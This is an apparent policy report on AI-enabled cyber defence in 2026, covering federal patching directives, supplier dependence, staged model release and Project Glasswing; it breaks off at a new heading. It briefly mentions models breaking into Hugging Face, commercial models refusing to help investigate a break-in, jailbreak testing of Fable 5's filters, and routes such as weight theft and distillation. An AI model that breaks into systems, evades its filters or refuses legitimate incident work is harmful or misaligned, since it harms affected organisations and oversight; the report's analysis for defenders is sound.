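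CISA's directive of 10 June requires federal agencies to rank vulnerabilities by whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage they could do once inside, according to the agency's summary (CISA (2026)). Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and can defer the others. In some cases they must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch, since patching does not remove an intruder. The ranking spreads out the work but ignores which agencies rely on each other, so two agencies that back each other up may still install the same faulty patch on the same day.

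The directive's repair timelines apply from 7 December 2026, too late for the PHP emergency. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, will require suppliers to follow matching rules from the same date, about six months earlier than planned. FedRAMP (2026) says it will revoke the certification of any service that still doesn't comply after 7 March 2027. That threat should speed up patching, but revoking a popular service's certification could leave many agencies looking for a replacement at once.

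The clearinghouse opened in July as Gold Eagle. It collects reports of flaws, tries to prevent duplicate scanning and decides which repairs should come first. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) promised patching at unprecedented speed and scale but did not say how many flaws had been fixed. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered such promises overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations set priorities.

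| Measure | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CISA directive to civilian agencies | 2 July | Issued 10 June, with repair timelines about to take effect |
| Vulnerability clearinghouse | 2 July | Launched in July, results unclear |
| Plan for government computing and an AI test range | 3 September | Completion unconfirmed, and the range depends on funding |
| Faster purchase of models from several vendors for national security | 3 October | Completion unconfirmed |

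The last two deadlines come from a memorandum on national security that Trump signed on 5 June, after a dispute with Anthropic.

### Who does the public work?

CISA needs staff to act on the vulnerabilities that AI models find. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025. The president's budget proposed cutting up to $707 million and 766 more jobs. CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, and an industry source said companies were no longer sure whom to share intelligence with. On 23 October, two days after the PHP patches came out, news broke that the agency's vulnerability response chief was leaving (DiMolfetta, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, 2026).

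Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argue in *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, 2026) that the cuts left a gap, which AI companies filled. They say government should lead work such as Anthropic's early-access programme, Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's Patch the Planet. Companies have reasons to protect their reputations and the software they use, but securing the nation is not their job. Companies can find flaws and write patches, but much of the difficulty is in installing those patches on fragile, understaffed systems that have to run continuously.

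The PHP emergency partly supports this criticism. OpenAI led the private preparation, and the plan it drew up afterwards brings in governments only at the third of five stages. But CISA confirmed that attackers were using the flaws and set a deadline for federal agencies, which no company could have done.

In late June Mullin, the homeland security secretary, acknowledged CISA's staff shortage, saying, "We are about half-staffed from what we need to be," and promised to refill about 600 jobs. By 9 September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearance, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). In October CISA began a year-long review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

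The administration disagrees with its critics about the role of companies. Cairncross warned against overregulation and called for closer collaboration with industry (Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*). He had earlier said that AI was exposing long-standing security problems, not creating new ones (Starks (2026), in *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). That is mostly true of software flaws, since the PHP flaws were decades old, but it is a poor defence of the cuts because people still have to repair old flaws. A better defence is that some experts doubted how well CISA protected critical infrastructure even before it lost staff. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and are expected to examine the cuts closely (Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*).

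### Britain's position

During the PHP emergency, the British government said that no large critical service was affected. A government can say this reliably only if it has checked which of its services run PHP and how much people depend on each one. CISA's directive requires American agencies to keep the information needed for such a check by identifying all publicly exposed machines and confirming their internet addresses each quarter.

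Britain also helps set the rules for handling flaws before they become public. On 15 July 2026 its National Cyber Security Centre joined CISA, the NSA and the Dutch and Japanese cyber centres in issuing guidance on good practice, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). Agencies that have agreed on procedures can warn each other faster when there is a leak like the one in October, though guidance can't prevent one.

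Tests by the AI Security Institute help the British government learn what attackers may soon be able to do, and with the proposed power to inspect AI companies, it would learn more about its suppliers. But neither the tests nor the inspections would keep a department's service running if a supplier withdrew.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted contract terms that would permit "any lawful use" of Anthropic's models. The company insisted on keeping its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to an analysis from Fudan University. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in February the Pentagon moved to cut off Anthropic and make its vendors do the same. It then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously applied to foreign companies suspected of helping spies. A judge blocked the designation in March.

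The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos by April, so the military was expanding its use of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that they were a threat. A government may be unable to carry out a ban on a company's tools if it needs a capability that only that company can offer.

Trump's memorandum of 5 June, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), deals with the same conflict without naming Anthropic. It criticises "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and tells military and intelligence agencies to update their purchasing within 120 days so they can quickly adopt models from several vendors. Agencies must also ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

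A contract can forbid a company from switching off a model, but a company that hosts the model can still do it. Read strictly, the memorandum would require agencies to run their most important models on computers they control. They would no longer depend on the supplier's servers, but they would have to buy enough chips, install updates themselves and protect the model from theft. If one set of government computers served every agency, it would become a new single point of failure.

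The memorandum offers less protection when the government itself cuts off a supplier. It directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year for essential work. Because the test is a "pattern of conduct", an agency can't easily predict when it might have to replace a supplier. Its only protection may be a waiver that someone has to request and approve after the problem has started.

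### Losing a supplier at short notice

The first task is to find every use of the model, including those inside products from other companies. Suppose a department finds 60 uses, each replacement takes a team three weeks to test, and the department has five teams. Replacing all 60 would take 36 weeks. A one-year exception would be long enough, but with 30 days' notice the department would have replaced only five by the deadline, so it would need a list written in advance of which five to replace first.

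The other departments would be doing the same work in the same month. Like the twelve banks that all chose supplier B as their backup, they might have a second supplier that can serve only a few of them. A central office should therefore reserve some capacity and decide beforehand who gets it.

Losing an AI tool for a few weeks can delay work for months. For example, a benefits office might receive 10,000 claims a week and be able to clear up to 12,000 with an AI tool but only 4,000 without it. If the tool is unavailable for four weeks, 24,000 claims pile up. Once it returns, the staff can clear only 2,000 more claims than arrive each week, so clearing the backlog takes another 12 weeks. During that time, the office needs people who still know the rules to pick out the urgent claims by hand.

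### What to put in the contract

These problems are cheaper to solve before a department signs a contract than during a dispute.

| Term | What it should require | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Portability | The department can export its data, instructions, logs and test cases in a common format | Instructions written for one model may work badly with another |
| Notice of changes | The supplier gives warning of each model change and keeps the old version available for testing | Urgent security fixes may not be able to wait |
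| Tested alternative | A second model regularly passes the department's own tests and handles a small share of real work | It costs money and may share errors or a data centre with the first |
| Orderly exit | Service continues for a fixed period, whichever side ends the contract | It can't prevent an outage, and a government order may override it |

Notice of model changes is the hardest contract term to get right. If every agency had to approve every update, some would keep using models with known weaknesses for months. A supplier could instead stagger its updates, starting with a few agencies that run their own tests. For an urgent fix, the first stage might last an hour.

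A contract can't preserve staff skills, so departments have to do that themselves. The benefits office could have staff decide one claim in 50 without the tool. These 200 claims a week would take about 5% of the staff's time, since they can decide 4,000 a week without the tool. This would also give the office a regular sample of human decisions to compare with the model's.

Departments also need to know what they have bought. In March 2026 the White House budget office required large agencies to send monthly reports on their technology, mainly to find waste (OMB's *Reinforcing Transparency Accountability and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026)). The requirement was due to end in October, after six reports, unless the office extended it. A permanent register of the AI model and cloud service each product relies on would be more useful for finding shared dependencies.

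### Should different agencies use different models?

The blogger prue argues in *AI in Government* (prue, 2025) that governments should deliberately use a variety of AI models. Leading models have similar designs and training data, so a single flaw could affect economic analysis, intelligence and infrastructure management at the same time. To reduce this risk, prue recommends buying from a range of suppliers, comparing several models' answers before critical decisions, and applying the strictest rules to national security, courts and essential infrastructure.

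From the 1960s to the 1980s, the Pentagon required that at least two factories be able to make important electronic components, a policy prue cites as a precedent. This protected the military if one factory closed, but both factories could still produce components with the same design flaw. Running one AI model in two clouds offers the same limited protection. Using different models offers more, but in the tests of shared errors, even models from different companies often made the same mistakes. Most of these models also run on Nvidia chips, as prue points out.

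Using different suppliers can make a service less reliable if the service needs all of them to work. Suppose that paying a benefit requires a tax office, an identity service and a benefits office, and that each supplier independently has a 2% chance of a long outage in a given year. If all three use one supplier, the chance that payments stop is 2%. If each uses a different supplier, an outage at any of them stops payments, and the chance rises to 5.9%.

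The result is different for the benefits office and the emergency agency that would help people if payments stopped. With one supplier, there is a 2% chance that both lose their AI in the same outage. With two independent suppliers, there is a 0.04% chance that both suppliers have a long outage in the same year, and those outages might not overlap. Governments should therefore use different suppliers for a service and its backup, but they have less reason to do so for offices that can't work without each other.

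Each additional model also has to go through security checks and testing, and staff have to learn its weaknesses. If one supplier's model is much better than the others, some agencies would have to accept worse results every day in return for protection against a rare failure. For routine work such as summarising meetings, that protection is probably not worth the extra work and worse results.

Searching for vulnerabilities is a better place to start because the tools don't have to agree or work together. In September 2026 Microsoft began offering selected agencies a preview of MDASH, which uses teams of AI agents to find flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*). If two tools each find 60% of the flaws in a system and their misses are independent, together they find 84%. In practice they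 will miss some of the same flaws, but the agency can still fix any extra flaws the second tool finds.

The June memorandum leaves unclear how much variety the government wants in its AI systems. It calls for "diverse suppliers", but it also tells national security agencies to share AI technologies where possible and to set up joint exchanges of data and models. Sharing saves money and lets a small agency use tools it could not build, but it spreads any flaw in a shared model. The exchanges could record which agencies have adopted each model and flag when a service and its backup rely on the same one.

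## When is it worth delaying the wide release of a powerful model?

Defenders need time to patch software, separate networks and rehearse fallbacks. A developer can give them some by letting them use a powerful model before its wide release. But each month of delay also keeps the model from people who want it for ordinary work and from security staff at organisations without early access. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how fast defenders make repairs and how soon attackers get a comparable model elsewhere.

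### From GPT-2 to the adaptation buffer

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote well enough for the company to worry about fake news and spam. It published a small version first and larger ones over the following months, releasing the largest 264 days after the announcement (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Software updates can't protect readers from fake articles, so the delay mostly gave researchers time to study the smaller versions.

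In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish measures that change a model or limit who gets it, such as staged release, from adaptation, which reduces the harm a capability does once people have it. Adaptation can make a harmful use harder to attempt, stop an attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. For attacks on critical infrastructure, their examples include better intruder detection, information-sharing networks, and spare capacity with plans for rapid repair. They expect limits on access to weaken as models get cheaper to copy. The computing used to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

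In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes an adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability, when defenders can prepare. Governments can track who is building the best models, because that takes enormous computing centres. Stopping a particular capability from spreading is much harder, because a good gaming computer can often do what took a world-class cluster a couple of years earlier. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

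The buffer gets longer if developers delay a model's release or forecasters recognise sooner that a capability is coming. A credible warning six months before a model exists gives a water company as much extra time as a six-month delay would, and no user has to wait, although the company must prepare without the model's help. Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. A new technique could suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer.

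*The Defender's Window*, by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar argument in the summer of 2026, after the company's models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders since earlier that year, but other companies had since published open-weight models only a few months behind. Brockman therefore urged every organisation to start repairing its systems at once. He had ChatGPT check his personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. That is an unusually easy case, because he owns the site and nobody depends on it. OpenAI also sells the tools he recommends, though he says competitors' tools would do.

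### The argument in four premises

The case for a temporary delay rests on four premises:

1. The capability will spread eventually, whatever one developer does.
2. Defenders can use the time to make attacks less likely or less harmful.
3. Attackers will not have an equivalent in the meantime.
4. The harm avoided is greater than the cost of delayed use.

If the capability would not spread without the release, withholding the model permanently might be better than delaying it. If defenders don't use the extra time, the delay only postpones the attacks. If attackers already have an equivalent model, the delay only holds back defenders and ordinary users.

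The premises are matters of degree, and they can hold for one kind of software but not another. They also apply more to particular capabilities than to a whole model. For example, a model's skill at writing exploits may justify a delay even if its skill at translation does not.

### What happens if both sides get the model together

Giving attackers and defenders a new model on the same day may be less safe than giving it to defenders first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a mathematical model in which a laboratory decides when each side gets the AI. An attacker and a defender then race over the same flaws, each attempting one step a week. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install everywhere. Once a patch is out, the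 attacker can also work backwards from it to find the flaw.

A step that succeeds with probability k in any given week takes 1/k weeks on average. The team's estimated success rates for two of Anthropic's models give these average times to complete all the steps for one flaw.

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
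| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides have Mythos, both work faster, but the attacker has fewer steps, and exploit writing improves most. The attacker's lead therefore grows from a week and a half to three weeks. When only the defender has Mythos, the defender finishes a week and a half ahead. Keeping the model from everyone would leave the attacker's lead at a week and a half, so Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two sides matters more than how capable the models are.

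The team calculates that the best exclusive period for Mythos is 24 weeks for two flaws at once and about 12 weeks for a single flaw. The 24-week period would make attacks about a fifth less frequent. These lengths deserve little trust. Nobody can observe the weekly success rates, so the team asked five copies of GPT-5.1, each in the role of a different security expert, to estimate them from published tests. The team also chose its own value for the cost of delay and assumed that attackers would have only the older model for the whole period. The conclusion that some head start helps is more reliable, because an exclusive period was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases when the team varied the success rates.

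### How much defenders can repair

Real organisations have many more than two flaws and repair them at very different speeds. The table shows the share of flaws that remain if defenders repair half of what is left every month, and if they repair half of what is left every year.

| Time since defenders got the model | Half repaired each month | Half repaired each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 94% |
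| 3 months | 12.5% | 84% |
| 7 months | 0.8% | 67% |

The monthly rate might fit a web browser, whose maker can update it directly. The yearly rate might fit operational technology, where engineers often have to wait for a planned shutdown. The American scheme announced in June 2026 would give the government a model up to 30 days before other partners, which would cover only the first row.

Even a small share of unrepaired flaws can be dangerous, because an attacker may need only one. An organisation that starts with 200 flaws still has 25 after three months at the faster rate. Defenders can reduce their risk faster than the table suggests by repairing the most dangerous flaws first.

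Waiting prevents less harm each month as repairs proceed, but users continue to go without the model's benefits. Suppose that releasing a model today would cause 100 units of harm, that the harm is proportional to the number of open flaws, and that each month of delay deprives users of 10 units of benefit. If repairs close half the open flaws each month, the first month of waiting avoids 50 units of harm, the second 25 and the third 12.5. A fourth month would avoid only 6.25, so the developer should release the model after three.

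At the yearly rate, the first month of waiting avoids only 5.6 units of harm, so the developer should not wait at all. If the slow repairs were at a power plant and the harm at stake were 1,000 units, waiting would be worthwhile for about 30 months, but attackers will almost certainly have an equivalent model long before then. Delay therefore helps most with software that companies can repair quickly. Equipment that takes a long time to repair needs protection that doesn't depend on patches, such as separate networks and physical limits.

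### Gans's bank and attacker

These calculations take the speed of repair as given and leave out how attackers respond to it. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2026), models both. In his model, a bank and an attacker each search the bank's software for unknown vulnerabilities. The bank repairs whatever it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one vulnerability to cause a breach.

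Policymakers can give the bank a defensive window, a period when it can use the AI model and the attacker cannot. They can also set the bank's liability, the share of the harm from a breach that it has to pay for. The window gives the bank time to remove flaws before an attack can begin, and liability determines how hard the bank works during that time.

Gans finds that making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it, even when there is a window. Greater liability leads the bank to repair more flaws, but an attacker who expects those repairs will hurry to find a flaw while some are left. This can cancel so much of the benefit that the bank's extra spending exceeds the reduction in expected harm.

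A contest much cruder than Gans's model, with no window, shows how this can happen. An attacker gains $1 million from a breach and pays $10,000 for each unit of searching. The breach costs the bank and its customers $6 million in total, and the bank pays $100,000 for each unit of searching. The chance of a breach equals the attacker's share of all the searching, and each side searches as much as is worthwhile given how much the other searches.

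| Bank's share of the harm | Bank's searching | Attacker's searching | Chance of a breach | Expected harm plus bank's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 units | 17.8 units | 77% | $5.15 million |
| 71% | 9.0 units | 21.0 units | 70% | $5.10 million |
| 100% | 14.1 units | 23.4 units | 62.5% | $5.16 million |

Raising liability from 71% to 100% makes the bank spend about $510,000 more, but expected harm falls by only $450,000 because the attacker also searches harder. The totals differ little in this example, so a government that chose full liability would do only slightly worse. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) similarly allows for the attacker's response, by having the attacker observe the defender's ability to test and repair before deciding how much to search.

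A window weakens this effect because the attacker is excluded while the bank makes its first repairs. Gans therefore finds that liability should be at least as high with a longer window as with a shorter one. In the main case he analyses, full liability is best if the window is long enough. But if delaying everyone else's access causes large losses, a shorter window with partial liability can be better.

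When a policymaker chooses the window and liability together, the best policy may be withholding the model, staging access or releasing it immediately. The earlier example gives a rough idea of when each would apply:

- **Staged access** is best when early repairs avoid more harm than the delay costs, as they did for three months at 10 units a month.
- **Immediate release** is best when wide use is so valuable that even the first month costs too much. If a month's delay cost 60 units, the 50 units of harm avoided would not justify it.
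- **Withholding** is best when too much harm would remain however long defenders prepared. If a fifth of the flaws were in equipment that nobody will ever patch, 20 units of harm would remain, and wide release would have to be worth more than that.

Gans also considers AI that makes searching more productive for both sides. Such AI makes staged access the best policy in more situations, but it doesn't necessarily make the best window longer. In the example, if defenders repaired half the remaining flaws each week instead of each month, the best window would fall from three months to about five weeks.

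Gans's policy results apply when the bank's initial exposure is small, so they may not carry over to a hospital with years of unpatched software. Gans's model also has a single defender who finds the flaw, repairs it and suffers the breach. In practice, a software company often makes the patch, its customers install it, and the public bears much of the harm. If the company pays for little of that harm, early access alone gives it a weak reason to hurry. Liability also works less well on a publicly owned water company, because its customers would probably end up paying the damages.

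### How long attackers have to wait

Open-weight models limit how long the buffer can last, because once one of them matches the restricted model, anyone with enough computing power can run the open one. Estimates of how far they lag behind vary with the skill tested. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Its index of general ability showed an average lag of four months since January.

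The gap between models can be larger on the hardest tasks than it is on average. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to TechInformed, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model never ran code of its choice in 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest comparison models, with their safeguards switched off, did so in an average of 20 of the 41. Browser makers therefore had a longer buffer than the general figures suggest.

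That advantage may not last. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the model in October. The Next Web reported that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. It may well deter casual misuse, but Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and a capable group could train the model on the missing material.

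Attackers still need the means to run such a model. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which few small criminal groups own, although they may be able to rent them. Smaller models can be very cheap. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models.

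The buffer can also end early for some attackers. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from a think tank that studies AI policy, lists three routes:

- **Theft of the weights** gives the thief a full copy, which the developer cannot withdraw.
- **Unauthorised access** gives an intruder use of the hosted model until somebody notices. City AM's *Why Mythos could destroy Britain’s banking industry* says a group in a private chat channel reportedly reached Mythos through one of Anthropic's suppliers on the day it was announced.
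- **Distillation** means training another model on the restricted model's answers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable in this way to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder. An accusation is not proof, but a model that many people can query is hard to protect from this.

Attackers can also find a particular flaw without any comparable model. Two teams independently found the same PHP flaw in August 2026, and an unknown sender tried to use it in October, before the patch came out. An organisation should therefore treat the time open-weight models take to catch up as the longest it is likely to have, and plan to repair its most exposed systems much sooner.

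Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender finishes in time. If defenders complete protection at an average rate of μ a year, attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of λ a year, and the window lasts τ years, the chance that protection comes before both the substitute and the public release is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With a six-month window and attackers who need six months on average to find a substitute, λ is 2. If the work has a 50% chance of being finished within a month, as for the quickly repaired software in the table, the formula gives an 80% chance of success. If it has a 50% chance of being finished within a year, the chance of success is 19%. An unlimited window would raise these figures only to 81% and 26%, because attackers could still find a substitute before the work was finished.

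The formula assumes that different attackers obtain substitutes independently, at a constant rate. A new open-weight model breaks that assumption because it becomes available to all of them on the same day. Defenders who started work when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 had eleven days before the company published the weights in July.

### Who pays for the delay

Delays can hurt the people they are meant to protect. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable for longer while they wait for the best security tools. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, says restrictions may at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders at a disadvantage. Commey's analysis supports part of this. A foreign intelligence agency may be able to steal a model or buy access through an intermediary, but a small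 hospital has to wait for the release, so the delay could be longer for the hospital than for its most dangerous opponent.

One reply is to give more defenders early access. Their need for it doesn't justify a public release, which would also give the model to less skilled attackers who would otherwise have no substitute. Developers can also restrict dangerous uses instead of the whole model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes a filter that would block most users from asking the model to write an exploit, for example, but allow verified researchers to do so. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes a scheme in which developers promote low-risk capabilities to everyone, manage access to medium-risk ones, and deny the riskiest to all but selected defenders.

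Anthropic did something similar in June 2026 when it released Fable 5, which is Mythos with added safeguards. This gave ordinary users most of the model's abilities while keeping the riskiest ones restricted. But filters sometimes block legitimate requests, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it investigate a break-in. A hospital under attack can't wait a week for its identity to be verified, so verification has to happen beforehand.

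Restricting a model's release also gives power to whoever makes that decision. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that governments should invest in resilience and avoid extraordinary controls on AI companies. AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, so a government that wanted to stop a capability from spreading would have to license models and restrict open weights. They ask supporters of such controls where they would stop. The American government once treated encryption software as an arms export and investigated a programmer for releasing it, although encryption later became the basis of online banking.

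Governments could also misuse a safety review. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* points out that Washington's interest in reviewing models followed its public clash with Anthropic over military use, which raised concerns that officials could use reviews to punish companies. Companies have mixed motives too. Commey notes that a developer earns money from controlled access and keeps its customers dependent whether or not the restriction improves security.

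These arguments are good against open-ended control but weaker against a short delay with a published purpose and end date. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run", and they consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure. Toner also dislikes permanent restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan's remaining disagreement with supporters of delay is about priorities, because a government that has delayed a model may feel it has dealt with the problem and neglect hospitals and power grids. A temporary power may also become permanent, though an automatic end date would make that less likely if extending it required a public decision.

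Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, objects that the problem is the general rise in AI capabilities, not any one model. A single developer can give defenders more time only while it is ahead. If three companies reach the same capability within a month, whichever releases first determines how long defenders have. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further, arguing that freely available models have already made limits on access pointless. That is close to true for pump controllers, but even a four-month lead is useful for software whose makers can fix half its flaws in a month.

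A head start can also be wasted, since defenders may lack staff or may use the model to find flaws without repairing them. The companies with early access to Mythos did use it, and Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that they more than doubled their disclosures of vulnerabilities relative to comparable Chinese and Russian firms. But even when a disclosed flaw has a patch, users aren't protected until they install it. Developers could require progress reports for continued early access and give slow groups engineers as well as software. Mosk studied large firms that maintain software used across the economy, so the results are little evidence of how a county water company would use the same head start.

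### Failures that only wide use reveals

Delaying a release does not by itself prevent faults that appear only when many organisations use the model. A security team that spends six months looking for flaws in software will not discover that the model misreads a certain kind of prescription, or that thousands of agents overload a payment system when they restart together. If the developer then releases the model to everyone at once, all its users will be exposed to those faults at the same time.

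Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study how to regulate a system whose harms are uncertain. Taxing the expected harm does not produce the best result, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them expects. They propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release the system publicly or withdraw it. Delaying release in this way provides information about the system's harms as well as time to fix problems.

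A larger trial can reveal rarer failures. If each organisation sends a model 1,000 requests a day, and one request in a million triggers a serious failure, a trial with 100 organisations has a 95% chance of at least one such failure within a month. If only one request in 100 million triggers it, the chance falls to 3%, and the trial would need 10,000 organisations to get back to 95%. Developers should therefore expand access in steps, so that rarer failures can show up while most of the world still runs without the model.

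Other failures depend on how many organisations use the model at the same time. If a payment network can cope with 5,000 agents restarting at once but not with 8,000, a trial with 1,000 won't reveal the fault. Expanding the release from 1,000 agents to 10,000 would expose it while limiting the damage to a fraction of eventual users. The developer can also test for the fault by disconnecting and reconnecting a whole group at an agreed time, when staff are ready to take over.

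To reveal silent errors, trial participants should regularly give the model cases with known answers and pool the results through the developer. The participants also need to be varied, because a trial run entirely by large software firms would not show how the model works with the old equipment and overworked staff of a rural clinic. As with patches, organisations that back each other up should join at different stages.

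Each expansion of access must also be reversible. A developer can pause a hosted model for its newest users, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. Withdrawing a model becomes harder as organisations come to depend on it, so they should prove they can work without it before the next group gets access.

### When to open the next stage

Commey recommends tying wider access to concrete results, such as tested patches, protected systems, coverage of open-source components, and help for organisations that could not otherwise act. Reaching a set date would not show that any of this had been done. For a model with strong hacking skills, the stages of release might look like this.

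| Who gets access | What should be true before access widens |
|---|---|
| Makers of widely used software, and network companies that protect many others | Most of the serious flaws they found have tested patches, and maintainers can keep up with new reports |
| Operators of essential services, including small ones, and the firms that support them | Operators have patched or shielded the systems that attackers can reach, and have practised working without the model |
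| The public, through a hosted service that filters dangerous requests | The service has run long enough to reveal rare failures, and the developer has explained every serious one |
| Anyone, through open weights | Removing the filters would give attackers little that they cannot already download |

The conditions for wide release should measure the protection already in place. If a company finds 1,000 flaws and its customers have installed fixes for 100, only those 100 should count. Someone other than the developer should check the count, because the developer may gain from an early release or from a long period of exclusive sales.

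Some events should speed up the timetable, and others should slow it down. Commey lists new foreign open-weight models, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that users are removing safeguards, and failure to deploy promised repairs. If an equivalent open-weight model appears, attackers no longer have to wait for the release, so the developer should give every remaining defender access immediately. A serious unexplained failure in a hospital is a reason to stop expanding access, even if the security repairs are complete.

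Missed repair targets are the hardest reason for delay to judge. If a software company needs two more weeks to finish testing a patch, a short extension may prevent a great deal of harm. But operators of power plants that are waiting for their annual shutdowns will fix only about 6% of the remaining flaws in another month, and they would do better to disconnect the exposed equipment than to ask for more time.

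## What did early access for defenders achieve, and whom did it leave out?

Anthropic put staged release into practice on 7 April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could repair widely used software. They soon found thousands of serious flaws, but these were repaired much more slowly, and many small operators of essential services did not take part.

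### Who got in, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names the eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Beyond the credits, participants paid $25 for each million tokens (pieces of words) the model processed as input and $125 for each million it generated.

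It made sense to start with big software makers. When Mozilla repairs its Firefox browser, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people without access to Mythos. But those updates don't fix flaws in a hospital's own booking system.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each first had to meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people, so the new members were still mostly large or widely relied upon. Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. With about 200 members, the programme had reached at most one in a thousand of them.

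The US government may have slowed this growth. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* cites reports that the administration had opposed an earlier plan to add 70 organisations. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) says officials reportedly cited a shortage of computing power when they stalled wider access.

The public got a version of the model on 9 June, nine weeks after the launch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity filters, went only to Glasswing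 partners, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

Only a week before this release, Anthropic had written that no developer that it knew of, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Its tests of the new filters did not rule out a bypass. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, and found none, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

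### The June restrictions

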